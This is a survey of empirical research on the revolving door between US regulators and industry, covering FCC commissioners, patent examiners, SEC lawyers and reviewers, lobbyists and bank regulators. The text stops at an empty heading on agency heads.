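# Empirical studies of the revolving door between regulators and industry

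## How a job in industry could change a regulator's decisions, and the first tests at the FCC

The revolving door is the movement of people between government bodies and the industries those bodies regulate or deal with. A move is outbound when an official leaves government for a job in the regulated industry, or in a law or lobbying firm that serves it, and inbound when someone from one of those businesses takes a government job. Emery and Faccio (2024), in *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, examined the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018. More than half of the firms had at least one such person who had earlier worked for a US executive branch agency.

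The main worry about the revolving door is regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Capture can be partial, and Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, stress that its degree and kind vary from one agency to the next. Defenders of the revolving door reply that agencies need staff who understand the industry, and that firms comply better when they employ people who understand the regulator. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, complain that people in this debate still condemn or defend the revolving door as a whole, as if it were a single practice.

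It is hard to settle by example whether the prospect of an industry job changes a regulator's decisions. In January 2011 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, telephone and cable companies, approved the merger of the cable company Comcast with the broadcaster NBCUniversal. Meredith Attwell Baker, one of the five commissioners, voted in favour. That May she announced that she was leaving to become the merged company's chief lobbyist. *The FCC's Revolving Door Is Shameless* (Downie, 2011) attacked the move. But three of her four colleagues had also voted for the merger, and her career alone cannot show whether she would have done the same with no job in prospect.

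Moves from industry to a regulator raise the same difficulty. Tom Wheeler, FCC chairman from 2013 to 2017, had earlier been a leading telecommunications lobbyist. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, counts that history against him in *Tom Wheeler's False Promise* (2024). But in 2015 his commission adopted net neutrality rules that the large cable and telephone companies fought in court.

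### Five ways a career could matter

The oldest suspicion is that officials go easy on firms in exchange for a later job, or in hope of one. Researchers call this the quid pro quo hypothesis. Explicit bargains occur. Eckstein and colleagues recount that Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, went to prison for nine months after she approved an inflated contract with Boeing to improve her chances of a job there.

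A bargain of that kind leaves evidence, but De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain how the exchange could work without one. In their model, a firm wants permission to make a product that is worth G to it. With probability q the product is unsafe and would do damage D to other people, where D > G > qD. The government should therefore block the product if it knows of the danger and allow the product if it knows nothing either way. An official at the agency looks for evidence of danger. If the official finds some and keeps quiet, the firm gets its permit.

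The firm cannot sign a contract to reward the official's silence. If it deals with the agency only once, it has no reason to keep an informal promise after it gets the permit, and the official can foresee this. But a firm that expects to deal with many officials over the years has a reason to keep its promise, because hiring the silent official publicly shows the next one that silence is rewarded. A bribe would not show this, because both sides have to hide it. In the model, the risk of leniency is therefore greatest where the same firms deal with the same agency repeatedly.

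Under the human capital hypothesis, by contrast, the prospect of a job in industry leads officials to enforce harder, because employers pay for proven skill and knowledge of the rules, and tough enforcement demonstrates that skill. A law firm that defends companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for instance, has good reason to want a lawyer who has built strong cases against such companies. In *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) contrast this hypothesis with one they call "rent seeking", in which SEC lawyers relax their efforts to build networks or please prospective employers.

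The usual theoretical reference for the human capital view is a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che. In the model, employers cannot observe a regulator's quality directly, so the regulator signals it through aggressive monitoring. But as De Chiara and Schwarz summarise the model, the prospect of an industry job affects both the official's incentive to acquire expertise and the later temptation to favour the firm. Tolerating some collusion can even be beneficial in the model, because officials who hope to profit from it work harder at monitoring.

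Salant (1995) is often cited beside Che, but his model is about investment, not displaying skill. A regulated utility has to invest in equipment before it knows how the regulator will treat it. If the firm's managers and the regulators all leave office on the same known date, neither side has much reason to cooperate as that date approaches, so the firm invests little. Staggered terms and the prospect of a later job extend the relationship, so each side can respond to what the other did before. The revolving door then improves the industry's performance without making regulators stricter.

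Officials may also profit from the rules themselves. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, describe a "regulatory schooling" hypothesis in which people join a regulator to learn complex rules and later sell that knowledge, which may give them a reason to favour complexity while in office. Zheng argues more broadly in *The revolving door* that officials who plan to sell compliance advice or legal defence gain from anything that enlarges the market for these services, including higher penalties, wider jurisdiction and flexible standards in place of clear-cut rules. A study that counts enforcement actions would make such an official look tough and public-spirited, but the public could still be worse off because it would be paying for rules more elaborate than the problem requires.

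Regulators who once worked in an industry can also sympathize with it, even if they expect nothing in return. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies*, uses the term "cognitive capture" for the influence that a former employer's outlook may have on a regulator. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, distinguished past industry jobs from hoped-for ones among Australian nursing home inspectors. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry were less tough in their attitudes to enforcement. Identification with the industry, and sympathy with firms that struggled to meet standards, were associated instead with hoping for a future industry job. The study measured attitudes, not decisions, but it suggests that past and hoped-for industry jobs can affect the same workforce differently.

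Finally, former officials may sell their connections after they leave. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, describe the concern that former officials' contacts and inside information could give their new employer undue influence over their old agency. Emery and Faccio count both personal connections and technical expertise as "knowledge", since a firm may hire for either. The difference matters a great deal to the public, because a firm may use expertise to follow the rules but a friend at the agency to escape them.

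The five mechanisms differ in whom they affect and when, which is what makes them testable.

| Mechanism | Conduct towards the industry in general | Conduct towards one employer | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency in hope of a job | Softer if many firms are possible employers | Softer towards the likely employer | Before an outbound move |
| Strictness to display skill | Stricter | No special favour | Before an outbound move |
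| Schooling in complex rules | More rules, or more complex ones | No special favour | When new rules make knowledge valuable |
| Sympathy from an earlier job | Softer | Perhaps softest towards the former employer | From the first day after an inbound move |
| Connections sold later | No change while the official is in office | Former colleagues favour the new employer | After an outbound move |

### Separating incentive from selection

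The simplest test compares officials who later joined the industry with officials who did not. Suppose the leavers turn out to have been harsher on firms. The gap between the two groups is the sum of two parts:

gap = (leavers' harshness with a job in view − the same people's harshness with no job in view) + (leavers' harshness with no job in view − stayers' harshness)

The first bracket is the effect of the incentive. The second is selection, the difference that exists because the people who leave are not the same kind of people as those who stay. Researchers cannot tell how much of the raw gap comes from each, because they cannot observe how the leavers would have behaved without the prospect of an industry job.

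Lucca and colleagues traced the careers of some 34,000 current and former bank regulators and found that the better educated moved to the private sector sooner. If better educated examiners also find more faults in a bank's books, leavers will look tough because of selection, even if no examiner thought about a future employer. Selection can also occur at entry. Law and Long note that restrictions on later employment may discourage ambitious people from entering public service, so such restrictions could change who regulates as well as how regulators behave.

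Some of the regulators who stayed may also have wanted an industry job, gone easy on firms to get one, and never received an offer. A raw comparison between those who left and those who stayed treats these people as unaffected by the incentive, which can hide a real effect.

A within-official comparison, which compares an official's decisions about a future employer with the same official's decisions about other firms, removes much of the problem. Ability, education and temperament are the same on both sides, so they cannot explain a difference. But an official may join a firm because its work was good, in which case the favourable decisions were deserved, so a careful study also has to check the quality of the cases. The method also cannot detect the influence of a future job on officials who are lenient towards every possible employer, or strict towards all of them to display skill, because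 they treat the future employer like the rest.

So the two kinds of comparison can give opposite answers and both be right. Elisabeth Kempf's 2020 study of 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's is an example from outside government. According to Emery and Faccio, Kempf found that investment banks were on average more likely to hire the more accurate analysts, which fits the human capital view. But she also found that an analyst who was lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there.

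### Votes at the FCC

Political scientists ran the first statistical tests, using votes at the FCC. Votes are useful evidence because all the commissioners face the same case at the same time. If one votes for the broadcaster and another against, the merits of the case cannot explain the difference.

According to Emery and Faccio, William Gormley's 1979 study found that moves from broadcasting into the FCC were associated with a higher likelihood of decisions favourable to broadcasters. Officials may have brought sympathy for the industry from their old jobs, but selection could also explain the result. People who choose a career in broadcasting may already have thought well of broadcasters, and a president who wants light regulation may nominate them for that reason. A within-official comparison is harder for inbound moves than for outbound ones because a former broadcaster has no voting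 record from before the broadcasting job. One could compare the same commissioner's votes on broadcasting with his votes on telephone companies, but the two subjects differ in more than which firms are involved.

Jeffrey Cohen's *The Dynamics of the Revolving Door on the FCC* (1986) extended the work by looking at exit as well as entry. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2021), an earlier draft of their paper, reports that Cohen found industry background unimportant in explaining how commissioners voted, which would contradict Gormley. Secondary accounts disagree on this point, so it is safer not to treat Cohen's article as a clear refutation.

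Emery and Faccio report that the commissioners whom industry later hired had supported the industry less, which they count as evidence for Che's signalling model. Lucca and colleagues cite the same article for a different result, that commissioners who later joined the industry shifted their votes towards it in their final year of service, as one would expect of officials courting an employer.

These findings are compatible because one concerns how often commissioners side with industry overall, and the other concerns how that changes as they near the end of their terms. In a hypothetical example, a commissioner who will retire sides with industry in 60 of every 100 contested votes throughout his term. A colleague who will later join a broadcaster does so in 40 of every 100 until his final year, when the number rises to 50. The second commissioner moves towards his next employer's side as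 the job approaches, but he still votes against industry more often than the first in every year, including the last.

Cohen's results therefore give some support to each camp. The final-year shift is the better evidence about incentives, because comparing commissioners with their own earlier records removes fixed differences between people. The overall strictness of future industry employees could more easily reflect selection, since the ablest commissioners may have been both the most demanding and the most employable. But the shift could also have innocent explanations. The mix of cases may have changed in those years, which a comparison with the votes of colleagues who stayed on could test. Or a commissioner may have come to agree with the industry before looking for a job there. Both incentives may also operate in turn, with a commissioner building a reputation for toughness early and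 then becoming slightly more lenient at the end.

"Support for industry" is a rough measure when the firms an agency regulates compete with one another. The commissioner Kenneth Cox, for example, left the FCC for MCI, a long-distance company that was challenging AT&T's monopoly. A vote to help MCI was a vote against the largest firm in the industry, so a researcher has to decide whether to count it as support for industry or opposition to it.

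The greatest weakness of these studies is that they cover so few people. The FCC had seven commissioners until 1983 and has had five since. In the earlier period, terms ran for seven years and one expired each year, so even two decades of votes come from roughly two or three dozen people, only some of whom went on to work in the industry. Thousands of recorded votes do not solve this problem, because all of a commissioner's votes share one career path, and two or three unusual commissioners can produce the whole pattern.

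Researchers have tried several ways to work around the shortage. Katic pooled the careers of every commissioner at 17 independent US commissions from 1887 to 2000. Pawel Popiel studied FCC commissioners' speeches and statements from 1994 to 2017 instead of their votes. He found that revolving-door careers affected which topics commissioners raised, which the journalism site NewsLab summarises as industry influence over the agenda. Other researchers studied agencies where they could compare thousands of individual staff decisions or careers.

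## The case that the revolving door favours industry

The most detailed evidence that officials favour their future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from making or using an invention, and individual examiners decide who gets one. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, last revised July 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked those decisions to the jobs examiners took after leaving the office.

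### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

Most patent examiners join the office straight from university, and many soon leave to become patent practitioners, the licensed specialists who write and argue for applications. Pay is a large part of the attraction. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a practitioner with a law degree can start at up to $160,000.

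The "firms" in this study are law firms, because nearly all the examiners who make this move join one. An examiner who favours a law firm helps it to please its clients. Even General Electric and Lockheed Martin send most of their filings through outside lawyers. The cover page of the patent office's letters lists the examiner and the law firm, but not the company behind the invention. For example, when Google applied in 1998 to patent PageRank, its method of ranking web pages, the office wrote to Harrity & Snyder of Fairfax, Virginia.

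Examiners have room to do this. A supervisor must approve each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". Examiners cannot easily choose their cases, however. The office sends each application to a narrow technical group (one handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives), and within the group the allocation to examiners is close to random. Otherwise, an examiner might look generous to a firm merely by picking its easiest applications.

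The main data cover about 1.02 million applications, of which examiners granted 63%. The researchers made a within-official comparison by controlling for each examiner's general grant rate. They also controlled for each firm's general success rate, because some law firms file strong applications that any examiner would approve. If an examiner grants 60% of all applications, and a firm's success rate is usually 5 percentage points above average, the examiner would be expected to grant about 65% of that firm's applications. If the examiner instead grants 74%, the extra 9 points are specific to that examiner and that firm.

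Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firms that later hired them. The lowest estimate includes both controls. Limiting the sample to law firms that hired at least one examiner removes about 70% of the applications, but the estimate with both controls was still 7.6 points.

### Tests of motive

These controls cannot rule out that examiners joined certain firms because the firms' applications deserved to succeed. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran further tests to check whether this could explain the pattern.

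The researchers first looked at firms that might have hired the examiner but did not. Examiners cannot know years ahead which firm will have an opening, but they may well know where they want to live, so someone hoping to work in Chicago has a reason to please several Chicago firms. Excluding applications from the eventual employer, the researchers found that examiners' grant rates were 5.0 percentage points higher for other firms in the same ZIP code and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city. Admiration for the eventual employer's work cannot explain leniency towards its neighbours, although neighbouring firms might have similar clients.

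Examiners also favoured future employers more when the job market was strong. The favour averaged 16 points in years of strong private-sector job growth, against 7.4 in weak years. Law firms hired about three times as many examiners in good years such as 2005 as in bad ones such as 2009. An examiner who simply thought well of a firm's applications would have done so in a recession too. Decisions moved towards the employer when a job was more likely to come soon, as with the final-year shift that Cohen found among FCC commissioners.

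The last test, which used the examiners' education, most directly addresses the worry that good applications led to the job. Examiners who left tended to join firms near their old universities, presumably because they had friends or family there. They chose those universities before they decided any patent cases, so their decisions at the office cannot have caused the preference. These examiners granted more patents to firms near their old universities. Examiners who stayed at the office did not, so ordinary loyalty to a home region is an unlikely explanation.

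Leniency may not be harmful if examiners are usually too strict, so the researchers also measured patent quality by counting the later patents that cite each one, a common but rough proxy. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27% fewer citations, which is consistent with examiners approving weaker inventions. These patents were also broader. Examination usually adds about 65 words to a patent's shortest independent claim, which narrows what the patent covers. Examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words for firms that later hired them.

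Yet overall, the patents these examiners granted drew 6 to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that the leavers may have made better decisions in general, except where a future or possible employer was involved. Kempf found much the same among analysts at Moody's. However, the leavers also granted patents more readily, at a rate about 4.5 percentage points higher for firms of every kind. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to call this capture, since people who leave may differ from people who stay.

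The data do not establish an explicit deal between examiners and law firms, because a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. For example, an examiner may only want to avoid annoying someone who could soon be reading their job application. Nor does the study conclude that the government should restrict examiners' later employment. A ban could deter talented people from joining the office, and the hope of a law firm job may make examiners work harder. The study cannot weigh those benefits against the favouritism.

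### Officials who protect their prospects

Tabakovic and Wollmann could tell which examiners wanted a law firm job only by seeing who later got one. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) object in *Closing the Revolving Door* that studies like this leave room for other explanations, such as firms recruiting officials who already favoured business. They instead looked for officials who protected their job prospects while still in government.

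Federal law bars senior officials, for one year after leaving, from contacting their old agency on behalf of someone else to influence its decisions, which makes them less useful to a private employer. The ban applies only to officials whose base salary has reached a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official who hopes to move to industry therefore has a reason to stay just below the threshold, even if that means forgoing a pay rise.

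Payroll records for the federal civilian workforce from 2004 to 2021 show unusual clusters of salaries just under the threshold for the ban at 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator. The researchers estimate that 49% of staff at these agencies respond to the incentive to stay below the threshold, and that they give up $6,400 on average. The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013, and its cluster appeared only from 2014. That timing is hard to explain unless staff were avoiding the ban.

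Salary clusters show that officials value a future job outside government. The evidence on whether this makes them lenient is more mixed. The 33 agencies issued fewer rules than other agencies and imposed less paperwork, but agencies differ in so many ways that this comparison proves little. The change at the SEC is more informative. When the ban took effect, outside jobs became less valuable to attorneys above the threshold, and their enforcement activity increased. This increase fits poorly with the stricter SEC lawyers described by deHaan and colleagues. It also does not necessarily mean that the attorneys had been courting employers before 2014. The ban made a career inside the SEC relatively more attractive, and building cases is a way to advance there.

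The researchers also built a model to estimate the effects of different policies. In a summary for the website ProMarket, Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by only 0.5%, partly because officials could still keep their salaries under the threshold. Doubling the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials would reduce it by 50%, but would also reduce the supply of people willing to work in government by 4.1%.

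Prosecutors face a larger pay gap than patent examiners do. Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, put the top salary of a federal prosecutor with ten years' experience at about $190,000, compared with roughly $550,000 for a partner at a leading law firm who has no ownership stake. They followed 1,053 prosecutors who handled white-collar cases against corporations between 2001 and mid-2025, and found that 460 went into private practice.

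Corporate defendants got a lenient outcome in 37% of cases when the prosecutor later entered private practice, compared with 30% otherwise. An outcome counted as lenient if prosecutors dropped the case, declined to bring it, or agreed not to prosecute or to defer prosecution. When a large law firm defended the company, the average fine was $49,000 if the prosecutor later entered private practice and $147,000 if not. One would expect the most favouritism in these cases, because large law firms are the prosecutors' most likely future employers.

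The design is weaker than that of the patent office study. It compares prosecutors who left with those who stayed, and neither group received its cases at random, so Miller and Curry say they cannot make causal claims. They also checked a small group of cases in which defendants under the same docket number got different outcomes, and the future private lawyers were still 6 points more lenient. The result on fines is less stable, with the overall difference between the two groups statistically significant in only three of the paper's six models. The opposite incentive is also plausible. The federal judge Jed Rakoff, whom they quote, thinks the career benefits of convicting a senior executive more than offset any softening influence of the revolving door. Miller and Curry cannot test his view because their data cover only corporations.

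### Reviewers who came from audit firms

These officials were all leaving government, but researchers have also studied accountants who joined the SEC from private firms. The agency's Division of Corporation Finance reviews companies' financial statements, and many of its reviewers used to work for one of the four large accounting firms that audit most public companies. A reviewer who came from Deloitte may have to check accounts that Deloitte audited.

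In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) collected the job histories of more than 250 of these accountants and examined over 19,000 reviews. They measured review quality using financial statements that companies later had to correct, since these certainly contained an error. According to the McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, teams with no connection to the auditor caught the error 32% of the time, while teams that included one of the auditor's former employees caught it 16 to 19% of the time. The researchers' own 2024 summary gave a smaller gap, of about 30%. *The Accounting Review* has since accepted the paper.

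The connected teams were less likely to ask about the part of the accounts that turned out to be wrong, and when they did ask, the company was less likely to correct its figures. One might have expected the reverse, because a former Deloitte accountant knows how Deloitte works and where its audits could go wrong.

The effect is strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then tapers off. It is also weaker among people who held another job between the audit firm and the agency. Lingering sympathy for a former employer explains this better than hope of a future job, which would have no obvious reason to fade. Toynbee suspects that the reviewers are unaware of their bias. The SEC seems to recognise the conflict at first, since a reviewer has only a 3% chance of being assigned a former employer's client in the first year. That chance rises to 25% in the second year, when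 the bias is still near its height.

The gap comes from who reviews whose accounts. A former Deloitte accountant counts as connected when reviewing a Deloitte client and as unconnected when reviewing a KPMG client, so the gap is not evidence that people from industry make poor regulators. The SEC could narrow it by changing assignments, without hiring different people.

### Connections sold after leaving

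Former officials may also be valuable for the people they know. The best-known measurement of this comes from Congress, not a regulator. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had worked on a US senator's staff. Lobbyists must file public reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, and Draca later described these as crucial to the project because they let the researchers track each person's work.

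The researchers separated the value of connections from that of expertise by looking at how lobbyists' income changed when the senator left office. A lobbyist knows as much about health policy or Senate procedure the day after the senator leaves as the day before, but has lost a powerful contact. Any sudden fall in income should therefore reflect the value of the connection.

Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue on average when that senator left office. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for senators who were more senior or sat on more powerful committees. In a 2010 column on an earlier version of the work, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at about $177,000 a year. According to a passage of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), the fall did not continue an earlier trend, and it also appeared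 in a small group of cases where the senator's exit was unexpected. These findings make it less likely that revenue fell because the senator had been gradually losing influence or had left for reasons that also hurt the lobbyist's business.

This is strong evidence that clients pay for connections. But connections and expertise overlap, because some expertise concerns a single person. Knowing which arguments will persuade a particular senator, for example, loses its value when that senator leaves. The remaining 76% of revenue is not all payment for expertise, since a former staffer usually knows other people in Congress.

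More importantly, the study measures lobbyists' revenue, not what their clients got for the money. A company could pay heavily for access without changing any policy. And the lobbyists had worked for legislators, who can respond to a friend more freely than an agency that must justify its rules in court.

Dwidar and Thomas (2024), in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, came closer to measuring influence over regulators. US agencies must invite public comments on a proposed rule before they issue the final version. The researchers collected the 1,849 comments that 50 interest groups submitted between 2000 and 2016. They used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of each comment's wording reappeared in the final rule, allowing for wording that both had taken from the original proposal. If former officials know how to influence an agency, it should adopt more of the language proposed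 by groups that employ more of them.

The study found no significant link for former government employees overall or for former agency staff. The result for agency staff is the relevant one for regulators, but only 49 of the 749 lobbyists in the sample had come from a federal agency, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Groups may also hire former officials for their hardest fights, which would make those lobbyists look less effective than they are.

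The method cannot detect two kinds of influence. One is persuading an agency to drop a rule, which leaves no final text to compare, although agencies formally withdrew fewer than 2% of the proposals in the sample. The other is influence before the agency publishes a proposal, when officials consult selected outsiders in private. Dwidar and Thomas think former officials may be most useful at this early stage, when they can tell clients what an agency is planning and help shape the first draft. If so, a well-connected group might have little left to ask for when the public comment period opens.

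## The case that the revolving door makes regulators stricter or more skilled

If employers pay for skill, officials who hope for a job in industry have a reason to be tougher than their colleagues. deHaan and colleagues tested this on the SEC's trial lawyers, who take companies to court. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement until early 2013, cited their results when critics said the revolving door had made his agency soft on Wall Street.

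### Trial lawyers at the SEC

The researchers followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases between 1990 and 2007, all against companies accused of misstating their accounts. They used civil cases because court dockets, unlike the records of the agency's in-house proceedings, named the SEC's lawyers. By 2011, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms and 11% for other employers. The rest were still at the SEC.

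Wins and losses are a poor measure of how tough a lawyer was, because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can mean anything from near-surrender by the SEC to full payment by the defendant. The researchers instead measured the money the SEC collected, which they call damages, and whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, since the SEC can refer a case to the Department of Justice. They also looked at whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally, which takes more proof and antagonises someone who could hurt the lawyer's career.

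Lawyers who left for law firms differed little as a group from the other lawyers. Among cases where the SEC collected damages, the damages were higher in theirs, but their cases were no more likely to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive.

A clearer pattern appeared when the researchers compared the law firms these lawyers joined. Firms that often defend clients against the SEC have the most use for a former SEC lawyer's expertise, so the researchers measured specialisation by how often each firm appeared for the defence in their cases. Latham & Watkins, for example, appeared six times. Lawyers who later joined more specialised firms had been tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than the 50th was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood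 of a charge against the chief executive. These percentages come from the researchers' September 2014 manuscript. The published article's abstract gives the same sample and overall conclusion.

The difference between the firms was smaller than the percentiles suggest, since a firm at the 50th percentile had defended one case in the sample and a firm at the 75th had defended two. The result for damages was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers ranked the firms by prestige instead of by their SEC caseload.

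The pattern could also arise because abler lawyers are both tougher enforcers and more likely to be hired by specialist firms. The researchers controlled for attendance at an elite law school, experience with SEC cases and each lawyer's estimated probability of leaving, and the results barely changed. They also argue that if ability were the whole explanation, leavers in general would have been tougher, not only those who joined specialist firms. But the same pattern would appear if specialist firms were the best at identifying the ablest SEC lawyers and hired them, which may be the case.

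The researchers add that the distinction need not matter for policy, since the SEC gets tough enforcement from these lawyers either way. But a ban on later employment would make the remaining lawyers less tough only if the prospect of a job had been motivating them, so the distinction matters when deciding whether to restrict such employment.

Comparing each lawyer's early cases with later ones would help separate the two explanations, but only 15 leavers had cases both in their final year and before it. The researchers found no clear difference between the two periods for this group. Across all leavers, charges against chief executives were less common in the final year, which resembles the final-year shift among FCC commissioners. This pattern also fits both hypotheses, because a lawyer who has already built a reputation and found a job gains little from one more tough case.

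None of the lawyers joined a firm they had faced in these cases, so the researchers could not check for the favouritism towards future employers that Tabakovic and Wollmann found at the patent office. Their results measure only how tough the lawyers were in general.

### Signs of influence at the SEC

Some of the results suggest the opposite. The link between joining a specialist firm and bringing criminal proceedings was weaker for lawyers at the SEC's Washington headquarters, where they can more easily build a network among senior officials. The other two measures showed no such difference.

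Damages were also lower when the law firms defending a case had hired more former SEC lawyers. This finding concerns connections that officials are paid for after they leave, and the same people may have been tough while in office. Khuzami told the *New York Times*, in Wyatt's *Study Questions Risk of S.E.C. Revolving Door* (2012), that a company hiring a former regulator wants someone with credibility inside the agency, and that people who cut corners there will not have it. If he is right, a tough record makes a lawyer's connections more valuable. But the evidence that hiring former SEC lawyers helps the defense is not firm. The draft that Wyatt described found no sign of this effect, and the later version found it for damages but not for the other two measures.

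The researchers also looked at moves into the SEC, using 195 combinations of lawyer and case for which they knew the lawyer's earlier career. Lawyers who had come from private law firms were neither softer nor tougher than the others. This result is compatible with the finding that SEC accountants missed errors in the work of their former audit firms, because the two studies measured different things. The accounting study matched reviewers to their own former employers, while this one measured only whether a lawyer had come from a law firm and how often that firm defended SEC cases.

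### Cases that never reached court

The most serious limitation is that the SEC does not disclose the investigations it drops. An official who wanted to please a law firm could help its client most by closing the case before it became public. Most of the lawyers in the sample probably had little say in whether cases were dropped, because the SEC's trial unit generally takes over only after the agency has decided to bring charges. The investigators who handle cases before then may face quite different temptations.

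deHaan and colleagues tried to get at this problem indirectly. When a scandal is all over the newspapers, the SEC has little choice but to bring a case, so a lawyer who wanted to be lenient would have to do it through milder charges or penalties. The researchers found no such leniency in heavily publicised cases. But publicity also makes a mild penalty harder to defend, so these may be the cases in which a lawyer would least dare to show favour.

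In *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015), published in the same issue as the study, the accounting scholar Rachel Hayes examined how the researchers had measured the lawyers' incentives and the quality of oversight. She called the study interesting and creative but judged its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions".

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected mainly to the study's scope. In *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), POGO says the researchers looked at "only a sliver" of the SEC's work and left out its rules for Wall Street, the exemptions it grants to particular companies and its decisions to drop investigations. POGO also describes how several former SEC officials lobbied against a 2012 plan to tighten the rules for money market funds. Luis Aguilar, a commissioner and former executive at the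 fund manager Invesco, sided with the opponents, and the plan stalled. POGO concedes that it is hard to know how much the former officials contributed. Aguilar denied that his background had made him sympathetic, and noted that he had opposed the industry on another matter.

POGO investigator Michael Smallberg told Wyatt that he did not dispute the findings, but that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any case reached litigation. Law firms value this early stage. Khuzami later joined Kirkland & Ellis for more than $5 million a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* quotes the firm's website, which mentions its former SEC officials and prosecutors alongside its success in persuading the authorities not to prosecute, an outcome that would not appear in a sample of court cases.

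### Bank regulators

Lucca and colleagues asked whether more people leave bank regulators when those agencies are strict, because they had no record of individual examiners' decisions. They took career histories from a professional networking website, covering the Federal Reserve, the other federal bank regulators and the state banking departments. They measured strictness by counting the most severe formal actions against banks, such as cease-and-desist orders and the withdrawal of deposit insurance, for each federal agency, state and year.

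The quid pro quo hypothesis holds that banks reward leniency with jobs, so it predicts that fewer regulators leave for banks when enforcement rises. The regulatory schooling hypothesis predicts that arrivals and departures both increase with enforcement, because knowledge of the rules is most valuable then.

Arrivals at regulators and departures from them both rose with enforcement, but arrivals rose far more. The coefficient on enforcement, measured in hundreds of actions, was 0.245 for arrivals and 0.040 for departures. Seven more actions in a state, about one standard deviation, therefore went with a rise of roughly 1.7 percentage points in a person's yearly chance of entering a regulator and 0.3 points in the chance of leaving one. On average, 4.2% of the people in the sample entered in a given year and 2.9% left. The pattern held when the researchers compared agencies and states within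 the same year, so national banking crises alone do not explain it.

The rise in departures is weaker evidence against a quid pro quo than it looks, because strict enforcement may increase banks' demand for former regulators. A bank under a cease-and-desist order needs people who know how to satisfy the examiners. Suppose that in a quiet year banks hire 20 examiners from an agency, 12 of them lenient and 8 strict. A crackdown then raises demand to 30, and the banks hire 18 lenient examiners and 12 strict ones. Departures rise by half, even though banks favor lenient examiners as much as before.

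There is good evidence that demand responds in this way. Emery and Faccio counted the phrases in federal regulations that impose binding obligations or prohibitions on each industry. In the year after a one-standard-deviation increase in that count, firms appointed between 16% and 29% more people who had recently left the agency concerned. The lower figure allows for changes that affected all of an agency's industries at once, and is less statistically certain. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) cites research by Bradley Hendricks and colleagues in which audit firms hired former staff of the US audit regulator in response to bad inspection reports. Morgan Stanley and Citigroup also advertised on LinkedIn for applicants who knew what regulators want, according to Business Insider's *Meet some of the big winners of the Wall Street-Washington revolving door*.

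The larger rise in arrivals can also be explained without a schooling motive, because agencies need more staff when banks are in trouble, and troubled banks shed workers who then need jobs. Lucca and colleagues found that moves into regulation were more common in states where banks were less profitable and failed more often. Departures rose in booms and fell around recessions. One of the researchers, Amit Seru, told PBS he was most surprised by how much these moves followed the business cycle, as they do in other industries.

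Lucca and colleagues call their test of the two hypotheses "admittedly naïve", because enforcement actions do not measure how complex the rules are and total staff movements could hide favours by individual examiners. In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a summary for the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, they again warn against treating the results as conclusive.

The researchers are more confident that bank regulators struggle to keep staff. According to the trend they estimated, 88% of people who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. The 1988 figure may be somewhat too high, because people can leave a brief job from decades ago off an online CV. Staff with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others, a large difference when the median stay was six years. The researchers conclude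 that tighter limits on later employment, without better pay or other inducements, could make it even harder to attract and keep able people.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), an earlier paper by the same three economists and Sumit Agarwal, used the ratings that supervisors give to banks. Lucca and colleagues report that it found more state regulators moving to the private sector where they had rated banks more harshly. Ratings are closer to an examiner's daily work than the rare orders that can close a bank. But harsh ratings also give banks a reason to hire people who can help raise them, so this result too could reflect demand for expertise, even if job prospects did not change how examiners behaved.

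### The heads of federal agencies

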